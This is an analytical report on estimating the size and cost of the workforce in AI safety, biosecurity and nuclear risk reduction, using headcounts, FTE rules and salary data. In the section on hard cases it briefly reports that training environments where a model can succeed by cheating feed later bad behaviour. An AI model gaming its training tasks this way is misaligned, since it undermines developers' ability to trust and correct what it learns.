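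Many people outside the policy field work in public health. Görlitz and colleagues list organizations including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the National Institutes of Health, the Strategic National Stockpile, the Department of Defense, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control and the World Health Organization. The CDC alone employs thousands of people, some of whom would be essential in a catastrophic pandemic even though their jobs exist because of ordinary disease. For instance, members of the CDC's Epidemic Intelligence Service, a two-year fellowship, help investigate outbreaks. They might be among the first to examine an engineered pathogen, but they spend their time on illnesses such as measles and food poisoning.

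An agency's total staff is a poor measure of how much work goes into preventing catastrophes. Lewis thinks existing work in biodefence and public health often leaves out the largest risks and mostly doesn't address the most likely ways they could arise. Founders Pledge estimates that less than 2% of government spending on health security is relevant to preventing catastrophic or extinction-level events. The same percentage would apply to staff only if catastrophic-risk work costs as much per person as the rest of health security. Vaccine stockpiles, for example, cost a lot but need few staff.

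### What exists in place of a nuclear headcount

Careers advisers have guessed in passing that several hundred people actually contribute to decisions affecting the risk of nuclear war, but this is an estimate of influence rather than a count of jobs. Three documents give firmer numbers for narrower groups: N Square's *Greater Than* (2019), a study based on interviews in Washington; Ploughshares' *Nuclear Field Survey Executive Summary* (2022); and the Stimson Center's *Catalogue of Civil Society Activities Strengthening Nuclear Security* (2023).

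| Source | Whom it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| N Square | Washington policy professionals who gave interviews | 72 people |
| Ploughshares | People who answered a survey of the nuclear field | 158 responses |
| Stimson Center | Contributors to a catalogue of nuclear security projects | 14 organisations and 3 individuals |

Ploughshares, a foundation that funds work on nuclear weapons, distributed its survey widely and describes a global community of activists, academics, advocates, philanthropists, researchers and journalists. It warns that the respondents are not a representative sample. If each response came from a different person, at least 158 people felt close enough to the field to answer. Several times as many could have received the survey and ignored it.

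These 158 responses and Bakerlee's 160 people don't show that the two fields are the same size, because Bakerlee tried to include everyone who met a strict definition, whereas Ploughshares used a loose one and heard only from people who chose to reply. Adding N Square's 72 interviewees to the 158 could count some people twice.

The Stimson Center's catalogue is meant to help people find programmes and experts. Contributors submitted 46 projects, with a median duration of about a year and a half. Eight of the 14 organisations are in North America, and most are think tanks or research institutes. Contributions were voluntary. The catalogue focuses on nuclear security, which largely means keeping weapons and dangerous materials from people who shouldn't have them, so it doesn't cover all of arms control.

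### Who belongs in the nuclear field?

The boundary between the inner and middle rings is harder to draw for nuclear risk than for biology. A health security specialist may spend a whole career on outbreaks that never come close to a global catastrophe, but almost everyone in arms control is trying to prevent events that would kill enormous numbers of people. Most of the arms control field could therefore count as the inner ring if people were classified by their stated purpose. Comparing that larger group with 160 biosecurity specialists would make nuclear risk look less neglected than it is on a matching definition.

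Applying Lewis's threshold of 10% of humanity to nuclear risk would give a much smaller group. A large war followed by a nuclear winter, in which soot blocks sunlight and harvests fail, might cross it, but a single terrorist bomb would not. People who work on preventing or limiting war between nuclear powers would stay in the inner ring, while many who guard against theft would move to the middle one. Whether to include people working on nonproliferation would depend on how likely one thinks a new nuclear state would be to start or widen a large war.

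Experts also disagree about which work reduces nuclear risk. Many arms control specialists consider a nuclear-armed cruise missile launched from ships or submarines destabilising, because an adversary couldn't tell what it was aimed at or whether it carried a nuclear warhead. Some deterrence scholars think the same missile would make nuclear war less likely by discouraging Russia from using its smaller nuclear weapons. A headcount based on people's stated purpose includes both groups, but anyone counting only the people whose work helps would have to decide which group is right.

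Many of the organisations work on both nuclear and biological risks, so their staff are easily counted twice. NTI, the Carnegie Endowment and the Center for Strategic and International Studies all asked for briefings on N Square's study and appear in the map by Görlitz and colleagues. The map also includes the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which trains specialists in weapons of mass destruction and has a separate programme on chemical and biological weapons. Anyone counting either field needs to divide these organisations' staff by programme first.

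### N Square's study and the people leaving

N Square, an initiative that five foundations set up to encourage new ideas in the nuclear field, began its study after a gathering in Utah in April 2019. About 40 people, roughly half of them nuclear professionals, were working on new projects there. In the final hours, the nuclear professionals began to describe how unhappy they were at work, and the conversation lasted 90 minutes. Over two months that summer, N Square interviewed 72 people, for just under an hour each on average.

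N Square deliberately studied only "a slice of the nuclear threats community". The interviewees worked in Washington on policy for nonproliferation, arms control, nuclear security or disarmament. This left out government, academia, funders and the communities most directly affected by nuclear weapons. Ploughshares counted academics and philanthropists as part of the field. N Square's definition suits a study of workplace culture in one city, but a headcount based on it would miss everyone in Moscow, Beijing, Vienna or Geneva, as well as government officials in Washington.

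The study reports that young people were already leaving and that the field was not replacing itself. Nuclear professionals blamed elitism, competition, a lack of diversity and poor work-life balance. Many early- and mid-career professionals feared that open criticism would damage their reputations. Interviewees also described organisations as top-heavy with senior leaders, advisers and fellows. The complaints in N Square's later retrospective, *The Greater Than Report*, include a culture so hostile that it drove good people out. Early- and mid-career staff also needed better pay, health insurance, parental leave and pensions before they could imagine staying.

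These accounts are good evidence of why people were dissatisfied, but not of how many left. The interviewees were all working in the field and could describe colleagues' departures, but their accounts don't give the rate at which people left. Measuring that rate would require following a group of employees over several years or comparing staff lists from different dates.

The study quotes figures from an article by Sarah Bidgood in the *Nonproliferation Review*. Nearly 40% of employees at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, would be eligible to retire by 2023, and 80% of the State Department's leadership could retire within a decade. The number of Americans taking the foreign-service exam fell by 22% between October 2017 and October 2018. None of these figures measures departures from nuclear risk reduction. People who are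 eligible to retire often keep working, agencies can replace those who leave, and most people who take the foreign-service exam will never work on nuclear weapons. The figures do support a narrower worry that the field could lose people with experience of negotiating treaties, even if its headcount stays the same.

The study also predates the pandemic and the withdrawal of the MacArthur Foundation, then the field's largest philanthropic funder, so it can't show whether the field has grown or shrunk since 2019. N Square has since received requests to extend the research to funders, professionals outside Washington and colleagues abroad.

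### The public workforce around nuclear weapons

The outer ring includes international organisations. Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, and the nuclear test-ban organisation runs a worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions. Their work is so close to arms control that they could reasonably go in the middle ring. The Atomic Energy Agency also promotes nuclear technology for power, medicine and farming, so the count should include only the staff of its safeguards department.

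It is harder to tell which national government staff work on reducing nuclear risk. The NNSA both maintains warheads and works on nonproliferation, so the 40% figure includes people who do either. Most staff at the US weapons laboratories design or maintain warheads, though a few have considerable influence on arms control. In the armed forces, officers who specialise in nuclear operations typically spend their first 10 to 20 years learning to run missiles, aircraft or submarines safely, with no say in policy. Their care reduces the risk of an accidental launch, but their job is to keep the weapons ready for use.

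Any of these totals would exclude some of the most influential people or understate their influence. Very few congressional staff specialise in nuclear weapons, but others cover them as part of wider work on defence strategy or spending. Senior officials at the Department of Defense, where the US makes most of its key nuclear decisions, also tend to have broad careers in national security. A count of full-time nuclear specialists would exclude many of these staff and officials. Counting everyone employed around the weapons would include them, but would give each the same weight as a member of a missile crew.

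## Who should be counted when many specialists are part-time or adjacent?

A congressional aide who covers nuclear weapons alongside the rest of the defence budget is hard to count, because she spends only some of her time on nuclear weapons, and only some of that time may help to reduce the risk of their use. Research statisticians have a standard way to count part-time work but no equally good way to decide whose work is relevant. That decision can change the estimated size of a field far more.

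### The official rule

The OECD's *Frascati Manual* defines a person's FTE as the hours they actually spent on research and development in a period, usually a calendar year, divided by the hours in a normal full-time job over the same period. A full-time employee who gives 30% of the year to research is 0.3 FTE. Someone on a 40% contract who works for half the year and spends 60% of that time on research is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12 FTE. For a whole organisation,

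FTE = F + h/s,

where F is the number of people who do research full-time, h is the hours everyone else spends on it and s is the hours in a full-time year. Suppose an institute has four people working full-time on AI safety and ten who each spend 360 hours a year on it. With a full-time year of 1,800 hours, its headcount is 14 but its FTE is 4 + 3,600/1,800 = 6.

The OECD's manual recommends collecting both headcount and full-time equivalents (FTE). Counting only people whose main job is research understates the effort, and counting everyone who does any research overstates it. No one can count as more than one FTE, but someone with posts at two universities is counted twice when employers' headcounts are added up. The manual also sets a rough minimum of 0.1 FTE, or about 20 working days a year. Statisticians should check whether anyone below that minimum contributes significantly, and anyone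 they exclude from the FTE total should also be excluded from the headcount.

That minimum keeps trivial contributions out of national statistics, but it could exclude a lot of work on a catastrophic risk. If 2,000 academics each spent 5% of their time on the subject, their work would add up to 100 FTEs, and a strict cut-off would count none of it.

The manual also counts some support staff, such as an accountant who works only for one research team. It excludes the general accounts department of a large company because that department's cost belongs in overheads. Hilton was unsure whether the operations staff of an AI safety organisation work on safety. The OECD's rule would probably include the office manager of a small research charity and exclude Google DeepMind's payroll department.

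Applying the convention to AI safety, biosecurity or nuclear risk would require data on working time. Statistics offices get these data by surveying employers, or estimate them from contracts and surveys of how academics spend their hours. McAleese, Hilton and Glass.ai worked mainly from public information, which rarely shows how people divide their time.

Counting part-time and adjacent specialists would also require a definition of the field. The OECD's Frascati Manual covers only research and development, so it leaves out advocacy, diplomacy and inspection, which make up much of AI governance and arms control. Its rule for classifying work by purpose applies to government budgets rather than people. If a defence ministry pays for research on fuel cells to power remote military posts, the money counts as defence research because the primary objective is defence, even though the content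 is energy. By the same logic, a vaccine project that a health ministry funds to control seasonal influenza is public health work, even if the method would also help against an engineered virus.

### Five substitutes for working time

Without records of working time, people who count a field have to use something easier to observe, usually the employer. As with McAleese's lists, this misses specialists at other organisations and can include colleagues who do other work. Even a single research group can be hard to count this way. McAleese put the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group in Berkeley, at 10 technical FTEs. One of its members said the figure was about 18, and added that some people listed on the centre's website don't work on AI safety.

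Job titles can help identify specialists inside large companies, and Glass.ai relied partly on them. But the OECD warns against classifying research staff by title alone, because what matters is the work a person does. Titles and team names also change when companies reorganise. OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team in 2023 and dissolved it within a year, according to Olson's column, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The team's two leaders left the company, but anyone who stayed and continued the same research in another group could have dropped out of a count based on team names.

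A third approach is to count the researchers who apply the field's label to themselves. The number of Google Scholar profiles with the AI governance tag grew from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, or almost 90% a year. McAleese's non-technical totals rose by about 70% a year over the same period, and even they probably exaggerate the growth. Some of the new tags probably belong to people who were already doing the work, and others to people with only a passing interest. In biosecurity, this approach undercounts the field, because many researchers doing relevant work never use the label.

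Publications give more direct evidence of what people do. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares three companies using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts only in 2023. Finke used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, about making AI more capable, or about something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how its share of safety publications changed over time.

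Anthropic's share clearly fell, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. The three companies' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so the study doesn't establish a firm ranking. Finke also cautioned that a paper in an index differs from a post on a company's front page, and that OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for its blog than Anthropic does.

Readers of Finke's cross-post found more serious problems. Finke's program hadn't searched the separate alignment blog where Anthropic publishes many of its safety results, so Anthropic's safety share was too low. Another reader pointed out that the companies rarely publish research that improves their best language models, which makes safety look like a larger part of language-model research than it is. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share relative to the other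 two. Finke acknowledged that it is doubtful how well the measure reflects the quantity of interest.

Even a complete list of publications wouldn't give a headcount. Suppose a company has 10 safety researchers who publish a total of eight papers a year, and 90 other researchers who publish a total of two and keep the rest secret. Safety would account for 80% of its published papers but 10% of its researchers. Finke suggested weighting papers by their number of authors, which would help with large collaborations but not with secrecy.

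The remaining option is to count everyone whose salary comes from money meant for the field. The people and the dollars then match, so dividing dollars by people gives a true cost per person. But a count based on grants would miss AI companies' own safety staff. General funding is also hard to count this way. The *Frascati Manual* gives the example of a government that pays a university a block grant of 100 units, 30 of which it allocates on the basis of research quality. The university may spend 40 on research one year and 20 the next. The government would report 30 units of research funding in both years, while the university would report 40 and then 20. A foundation that gives unrestricted money to a broad policy institute has similar difficulty saying how many specialists it supports.

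### Some hard cases

Among the hard cases, the easiest is a language-model researcher who splits the week evenly between performance benchmarks and alignment methods. McAleese's count would miss this person, while the OECD's rule gives 0.5 FTE. Applying the OECD's rule still requires someone to decide which work counts as safety. A benchmark that measures how well a model can break into computer systems is a safety evaluation if it leads the developer to restrict the model, but engineers can also use it to find what to improve.

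Safety staff are harder to count at a company that claims to have safety work everywhere. Anthropic told Olson that safety was "not siloed into one function", and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) offers some support for this. In April 2026 the company paused changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which its models practise during training, for about a month and asked the people who had built them to test and repair them. Anthropic has found that environments in which a model can succeed by cheating contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour later, so the repairs were relevant to safety even though the people making them had other jobs. The repairs could also be called ordinary quality control on the company's own product. Someone who spent the whole month on them and did no other safety work that year would count as about 0.08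 FTE, just under the OECD's minimum.

Anthropic also temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in an effort that began in early April. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. A headcount taken while all 150 were reassigned could have added them to the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had found in March, more than doubling the total, while a count in September would have left most of them out. The increase is much smaller in FTEs, because if the engineers spent an average of three months on the new work, they contributed 150 × 0.25 = 37.5 FTEs to the year.

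Much of that time may have had little to do with catastrophic risk. Reliability and privacy are normal concerns for any software company. Security is more relevant, since the wider effort included restricting access to the files containing Anthropic's trained models, which makes a dangerous model harder to steal. If a third of the engineers' time went to this kind of security, the contribution falls to 12.5 FTEs.

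Working time is a poor measure of what an epidemiologist contributes to biosecurity. A strict count includes only work whose stated purpose is to prevent a global catastrophe, so an epidemiologist who spends the year investigating measles counts as zero. If an engineered pandemic began the following January, the same person could be working on it full-time within days. An annual full-time-equivalent (FTE) count leaves out the value of having trained staff ready, which is a large part of what a public health service provides.

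Most of the substitutes fail for a physicist at a nuclear weapons laboratory who works on verification, which means checking that countries are keeping to a treaty. Counting by employer either leaves the physicist out or includes the whole laboratory. The title "physicist" doesn't identify the work, secrecy may prevent publication, and the salary may come from the same agency that pays for warheads. Counting by actual tasks, which the OECD emphasises, works better because it includes the hours spent on verification and excludes those spent on warhead design. Some hours would still be hard to assign, since knowing how to recognise a warhead from its radiation can be useful for both.

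### What happens when broad institutes count for less

The Leverhulme Centre researcher guessed that perhaps a quarter of the centre's listed FTEs were relevant. One way to test how much relevance affects the count is to apply that fraction to four broad organizations in McAleese's non-technical table.

| Organisation | FTEs listed | At a weight of one quarter |
|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | 50 | 12.5 |
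| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 25 | 6.25 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 15 | 3.75 |
| AI Now Institute | 15 | 3.75 |
| Total | 105 | 26.25 |

The non-technical total falls by 16%, from 489 to about 410. The whole field, which includes 604 technical FTEs, shrinks by only 7%, from 1,093 to 1,014.

The quarter was one person's guess about one academic centre, and it may not suit the others. Almost half of the reduction comes from the European AI Office, a regulator whose work has little in common with a humanities institute's. If the AI Office stayed at 50, the non-technical total would be about 448. Applying the quarter to every organisation in the non-technical table would be implausibly harsh, because some of them work only on advanced AI. It would reduce the non-technical total to about 122 but still leave the whole field at about 726, two thirds of the original count.

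### Does a researcher have to be aiming at the risk?

David Krueger, an AI researcher whose Cambridge group has 15 FTEs on McAleese's technical list, objected to Hilton's strict approach, arguing that counting only people who work "directly" on reducing existential risk discounts other researchers whose work is relevant. Two people might study the same way of making a model resistant to manipulation, one because she fears that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and the other because he wants a dependable product. Their reasons for studying the method don't affect whether it works.

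A strict count can also end up measuring a social group instead of a field. Hilton thought that people in effective altruism had started most organisations working on existential risk from AI, and that his focus on existential risk made him more likely to be counting a subset of that movement. Such a count could easily miss someone who does similar research without sharing the movement's concerns. A problem can therefore look neglected to one community while others are already working on it.

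There are still good reasons to count strictly. Relevance has no obvious limit, since better computer security, statistics and even mathematics teaching might eventually help with AI safety. A stated purpose is easier to check than relevance, and it gives some indication of what people will do next. A researcher who wants to prevent a catastrophe has reason to move on to whatever part of the problem remains unsolved, while one who wants a dependable product may stop once customers are satisfied.

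Under his rule, Hilton didn't count the time he spent writing 80,000 Hours' profile of AI risk, or anyone else's work at the organisation, although he thought people who don't work directly on the problem do a lot of relevant work. He also thought unclear cases, such as operations staff, mattered much less than errors in the underlying data. His 90% interval for the original estimate of 300 ran from about 100 to about 1,500.

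Krueger is right that strict counts measure how many people are trying to reduce the risk and are a poor guide to how much useful research exists. A strict count is still a reasonable starting point for assessing neglectedness, provided that the comparison also accounts for everyone else's useful work, either through weights or a lower score for tractability.

### Why the same rule affects the three fields so differently

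The choice between strict and wide counting makes a moderate difference to McAleese's total because he started with organisations that describe their work as AI safety, which already left out most of the people a strict rule would remove. Biosecurity and nuclear risk reduction are small parts of much older and larger professions, so a strict rule removes most of the people in a wide count of either field.

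We can calculate the effect of including adjacent staff by giving them a weight between zero and one. In the table below, the AI safety column uses McAleese's figures and treats the 105 FTEs at the four broad bodies as adjacent. The biosecurity column combines Bakerlee's 160 full-time specialists with an invented figure of 10,000 public health staff.

| Weight given to adjacent staff | AI safety | Biosecurity |
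|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,093 | 10,160 |
| 25% | 1,014 | 2,660 |
| 2% | 990 | 360 |
| 0% | 988 | 160 |

The strictest count is 10% lower than the widest for AI safety and 98% lower for biosecurity. Biosecurity has more people than AI safety only at weights above about 8%. A weight of 2% would match Founders Pledge's upper estimate for the relevant share of health security spending, though the share of working time could be different.

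Nuclear risk reduction is probably similar to biosecurity, since the laboratories, armed forces and ministries involved with nuclear weapons employ far more people than arms control organisations do. But the same calculation isn't possible without a headcount of the field's core specialists.

The AI column would be less stable if it had a comparable outer group. The four companies Glass.ai studied have more than 11,000 employees. One could count them all as adjacent by taking literally the claim that safety is part of everyone's work. At a weight of 25%, they would add about 2,750 FTEs. With them included, AI safety would stay ahead of the invented biosecurity field at every weight.

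That comparison is probably too generous to the AI companies. Many of their employees sell products or make models more capable, and some of that work may increase the risk. An epidemiologist's ordinary skills are much more likely to help in a catastrophic pandemic. Hilton similarly thought that much of the work on AI's other harms has little bearing on existential risk, whereas a lot of biosecurity policy is relevant to both large pandemics and existential ones. If so, a strict rule excludes more useful work in biosecurity than in AI safety, and comparing strict headcounts will make biosecurity look more neglected than it is.

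## How much more does a researcher cost in an AI company than in a policy institute?

A safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic costs about three times as much in base salary as a mid-career nuclear policy specialist in Washington. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) gives a salary range with a midpoint of $425,000. The midpoint is about $143,000 in NTI's *Senior Program Officer/Director, Global Nuclear Policy Program*, which asks for at least six to eight years' experience. The gap is much smaller at Google DeepMind, whose *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), for a team working on the risks of AI that could match or exceed human abilities, has a midpoint of $213,500, one and a half times NTI's.

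In cost per FTE, company shares widen the gap, while rent, travel and other overheads probably narrow it.

### Advertised salaries

Job advertisements are the best public evidence on pay, although they give ranges rather than what people earn. Two more come from employers outside the companies. *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* gives the technical pay bands at the AI Security Institute (AISI). *Research and Program Associate, Nuclear Information Project* advertises a junior post at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which monitors the world's nuclear arsenals.

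| Employer | Post | Year | Salary before bonuses and shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agent safety researcher | 2026 | $380,000–500,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment researcher | 2026 | $350,000–500,000 |
| Google DeepMind | AGI safety engineer | 2026 | $174,000–253,000 |
| METR | Technical staff, research | 2026 | $250,000–450,000 |
| AISI | Technical staff, all levels | 2026 | £65,000–145,000 |
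| NTI | Senior officer or director, nuclear policy | 2025 | $122,600–164,000 |
| NTI | Associate or officer, biosecurity policy | 2025 | $66,000–100,000 |
| FAS | Research associate, nuclear weapons | 2026 | $62,000–68,000 |

The midpoints are rough, because companies often change the ranges. Anthropic has also advertised its alignment research job at $315,000 to $340,000, in an undated version of *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, and at $280,000 to $625,000, in *Research Engineer / Scientist*. Depending on the version, the midpoint is between 2.3 and 3.2 times NTI's. Ranges can also fall. OpenAI advertised *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* (2025) at $310,000 to $460,000, then later lowered both ends by $15,000.

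The jobs also differ in how much research they involve. The FAS associate spends about half their time on research and the rest on logistics and operations. At the midpoint of $65,000, a full year of research would therefore cost about $130,000 in salary.

Comparing jobs in one city removes differences in currency and living costs. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) lists a salary range of £250,000 to £270,000. The midpoint of that range is four times the lowest salary in AISI's technical bands and 1.8 times the highest.

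The gap in base pay disappears at the top. OpenAI's head of preparedness, who prepares for the risks its AI systems pose, could earn a base salary of up to $555,000 (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). That is an outlier among safety jobs, but NTI's *President and Chief Executive Officer* (2025) gave an estimated salary range of $550,000 to $650,000. NTI also advertised for a vice president for biosecurity at $250,000 to $280,000, more than the midpoint for Google DeepMind's safety engineer. The threefold gap therefore applies to people in the middle of their careers, and comparing a company's researchers with an institute's executives would hide it.

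### Pay differences within AI safety

Technical researchers and policy staff earn different amounts even when they work on the same risk. AISI pays its technical staff a civil service base salary plus a technical talent allowance. At the highest level, a researcher's base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, so a policy official on the same base without the allowance would earn about half as much.

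The average cost of an AI safety worker therefore depends on the mix of jobs. Suppose every technical FTE earns $350,000, the midpoint of METR's range, and every non-technical FTE earns $143,300, the midpoint for NTI's nuclear specialist. With McAleese's 2022 counts of 300 and 100, the average is

(300 × $350,000 + 100 × $143,300) / 400 ≈ $298,000.

The average is about $258,000 with the 604 technical and 489 non-technical staff in McAleese's 2025 tables. It falls by 14% even though the calculation keeps pay the same. The real shift toward non-technical staff was probably smaller, because McAleese seems to have counted them more generously in 2025. Many technical researchers, especially at universities, also earn less than METR's staff, so both averages are probably too high.

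OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ only about a tenth of the 1,100 people in McAleese's count, so multiplying the whole count by an OpenAI salary would greatly overstate what the field spends on pay.

### Bonuses and shares

All three companies offer shares on top of salary, but the advertisements don't give amounts. Google DeepMind also offers its safety engineer a target bonus of 15%, which raises the midpoint from $213,500 to about $245,500. A more senior job there, *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*, has a salary range of $262,000 to $365,000 and a target bonus of 25%. With the bonus, its midpoint is about $392,000, not far below that for Anthropic's alignment researcher.

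The value of the shares depends on when and how someone measures it. For example, a researcher with a salary of $425,000 might also receive shares worth a hypothetical $200,000 a year when the company grants them.

| How to value the shares | Yearly total | Multiple of NTI's $143,300 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | $425,000 | 3.0 |
| At half their value, because they are hard to sell | $525,000 | 3.7 |
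| At their value when granted | $625,000 | 4.4 |
| At three times that value, after the price rises | $1,025,000 | 7.2 |

The value of shares when granted is the best choice for calculating cost per FTE, because it reflects what the company gave up to employ the researcher. A later rise in the share price can make the researcher rich even though the company hasn't decided to spend more on safety. The discounted value is more useful for predicting whether someone will take the job, since a cautious applicant may care little about shares that can't be sold yet.

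Base salary still has an advantage for comparing fields because employers publish it. An estimate that includes shares requires guessing the size of the grant, and in this example that guess alone raises the ratio from 3.0 to 4.4.

### From salary to cost per FTE

NTI's cost per FTE is the easiest to calculate, because its spending and staff figures describe the same organisation. It had at least 55 full-time staff in 2025 and spends an average of $21 million a year:

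$21,000,000 / 55 ≈ $382,000 per person.

Less than half of that is pay. ProPublica's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc*, a page of data from the organisation's tax filings, shows that NTI spent $26.1 million in 2024. About $5.1 million went on pay and benefits for 18 executives, senior staff, board members and consultants, and $4.2 million on other salaries. Together that is $9.3 million, or about $169,000 for each of the 55 staff. If about 40 of them are outside the senior group, their average salary is about $105,000, which fits the advertised ranges.

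Much of the rest probably pays for the staff's activities. NTI's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) describes workshops in New Delhi and Beijing, a simulated biological attack at a conference in Munich, and a campaign against nuclear testing in Nevada that included an opinion poll. NTI also sets up new organisations, so some of its spending may support people who aren't on its staff.

An average over several years is a safer guide to cost per FTE than one year's spending, which can be misleading. NTI's expenses rose by 37% between 2023 and 2024, while its pay costs rose by only 4%. Dividing each year's expenses by 55 staff gives $345,000 per person for 2023 and $474,000 for 2024. Individual pay can also jump, as it did for the vice president for nuclear policy, who received about $261,000 in 2023 and $477,000 in 2024.

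OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't publish budgets for their safety staff, so outsiders can't do the same division for them. A rough estimate can assume that a researcher there has the same other costs as an NTI employee, about $213,000 a year. The table uses this assumption for Anthropic and METR. For AISI, it shows only salary and the employer's pension contribution, which is 28.97% of base salary.

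| Organisation | Pay per person | Cost per FTE | How calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment researcher | $425,000 | $638,000 | Salary midpoint plus NTI's other costs |
| METR, researcher | $350,000 | $563,000 | Salary midpoint plus NTI's other costs |
| NTI, all staff | $169,000 | $382,000 | Average spending divided by staff |
| AISI, Level 5 researcher | £110,000 | At least £128,000 | Salary midpoint plus pension |

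On these assumptions, an Anthropic researcher costs about 1.7 times as much as an NTI employee, even though the pay is 2.5 times as high. The cost ratio is lower because rent, travel and meetings don't become more expensive when salaries are higher. If other costs rose in proportion to pay, the Anthropic figure would be about $960,000 and the ratio would be 2.5. The actual ratio is probably between 1.7 and 2.5, since some other costs, such as payroll taxes and recruitment, do tend to rise with salaries. The researcher's salary alone exceeds NTI's total spending per employee.

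Computing could easily widen the gap again. If each Anthropic researcher also used $250,000 of computing a year, the cost would rise to $888,000, or 2.3 times NTI's. Laboratory work similarly raises the cost per researcher in biosecurity. NTI's biosecurity staff work on policy, so its cost per person is a poor guide to the cost of someone who needs a containment laboratory. AISI's biology researchers may use outside laboratories, and that expense wouldn't appear in their pay.

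An employer's costs can change with the pay structure even when salaries don't. AISI's Level 4 salary range is still £85,000 to £95,000, but the base within it has risen from £42,495 to £47,355. At the present contribution rate, the higher base adds about £1,400 a year per person to AISI's pension payments.

Dividing by all staff also gives a lower figure than dividing by researchers. CSIS's *Program Coordinator and Research Assistant* (2026) lists about 250 staff at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, more than 120 of them analysts. If the same share of NTI's staff were analysts, it would spend nearly $800,000 per analyst. That figure applies to a headcount of analysts alone, and the $382,000 figure to one that includes communications, finance and administrative staff.

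### When higher pay means more research

Higher salaries increase the amount of research if they bring more people into the field, keep people from leaving or attract people who get more done. If the same people would have done the same work anyway, higher salaries only make it more expensive.

How much of an increase in spending goes into wages depends on how readily new researchers appear. Suppose all spending goes on wages, and a 1% rise in wages increases the number of researchers by e%. Then, for small changes, a 1% rise in spending increases

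- wages by 1 / (1 + e)%
- the number of researchers by e / (1 + e)%.

If e is zero, the number of researchers is fixed and all the extra money goes into wages. If e is 0.5, two thirds of the increase goes into wages and one third into hiring. Doubling the budget then raises wages by about 59% and the number of researchers by only about 26%.

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee used US survey data on wages and found that federal research spending substantially raised the pay of scientists and engineers, particularly in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that estimates of how much research the spending produced could be 30% to 50% too high if they ignored this effect. Firms that received no federal money also had to pay more, since they competed for the same people.

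Some hiring in AI safety may move specialists between companies without enlarging the field. For example, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on an AI safety team at Anthropic, as its head of preparedness. This enlarged the field only if Anthropic replaced him with someone from outside AI safety, or if he would otherwise have left the field.

Competition with companies also affects pay at non-profits. METR's *Careers* promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", so when the companies raise pay, METR's donors may have to pay more for the same researcher. An older METR advertisement listed pay of $158,000 to $276,000, while METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* lists $286,000 to $503,000. The jobs are different, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the increase comes from competition with companies.

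Goolsbee's percentages may not apply to AI safety. It takes years to train a physicist, but many engineers already work in machine learning and could move into safety. Google DeepMind's advertisement requires three years of software or machine-learning experience and lists safety research only as a preferred qualification. High salaries can attract such people quickly, especially if other safety jobs would mean a large pay cut. The growth in McAleese's technical count is consistent with a supply of researchers that responds fairly readily to pay, although he didn't measure that effect.

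N Square listed better pay among the things that early- and mid-career staff in nuclear policy needed in order to stay, so a modest raise could do more good than its cost suggests. If a $15,000 raise keeps a specialist with ten years' experience, the employer avoids training a replacement. The benefit depends on how many people would otherwise leave, because raising everyone's pay to keep a few would be much less efficient.

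### Converting spending into "effective researchers"

The "effective number of researchers" also allows comparisons between employers that pay differently, provided that the same wage is used for all of them. In the 2020 version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues use the average wage of skilled workers, which they measure by the income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree:

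E = D / w,

where D is research spending and w is the common skilled wage. If wages double throughout the economy and research spending also doubles, E stays the same. But if one laboratory pays its researchers twice the common wage, each of them counts as two.

Here is the calculation for Anthropic's safety researchers and NTI's staff, using pay alone and a round figure of $100,000 for w.

1. McAleese counted 40 safety FTEs at Anthropic. At the salary midpoint of $425,000, their pay comes to 40 × $425,000 = $17.0 million.
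2. Dividing by the common wage gives $17.0 million / $100,000 = 170 effective researchers.
3. NTI has about 55 staff and paid $9.3 million in salaries and executive benefits in 2024.
4. Dividing by the same wage gives $9.3 million / $100,000 = 93 effective researchers.

NTI has 55 people to Anthropic's 40, but Anthropic's team is 1.8 times as large when measured in effective researchers. That ratio doesn't depend on using $100,000 as the common wage, since using $150,000 would reduce both effective-researcher figures by a third.

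Using total spending instead of pay narrows the difference. NTI's average of $21 million gives 210 effective researchers, while 40 people at the estimated full cost of $638,000 each give 255, so Anthropic's team is only 1.2 times as large. Bloom and colleagues deflate total research spending, but here Anthropic's total depends on estimating its non-pay costs from NTI's. The calculation with pay relies on fewer assumptions, but it still depends on which headcount is used. With Glass.ai's wider count of 119 safety staff, Anthropic's 170 effective researchers would become about 506.

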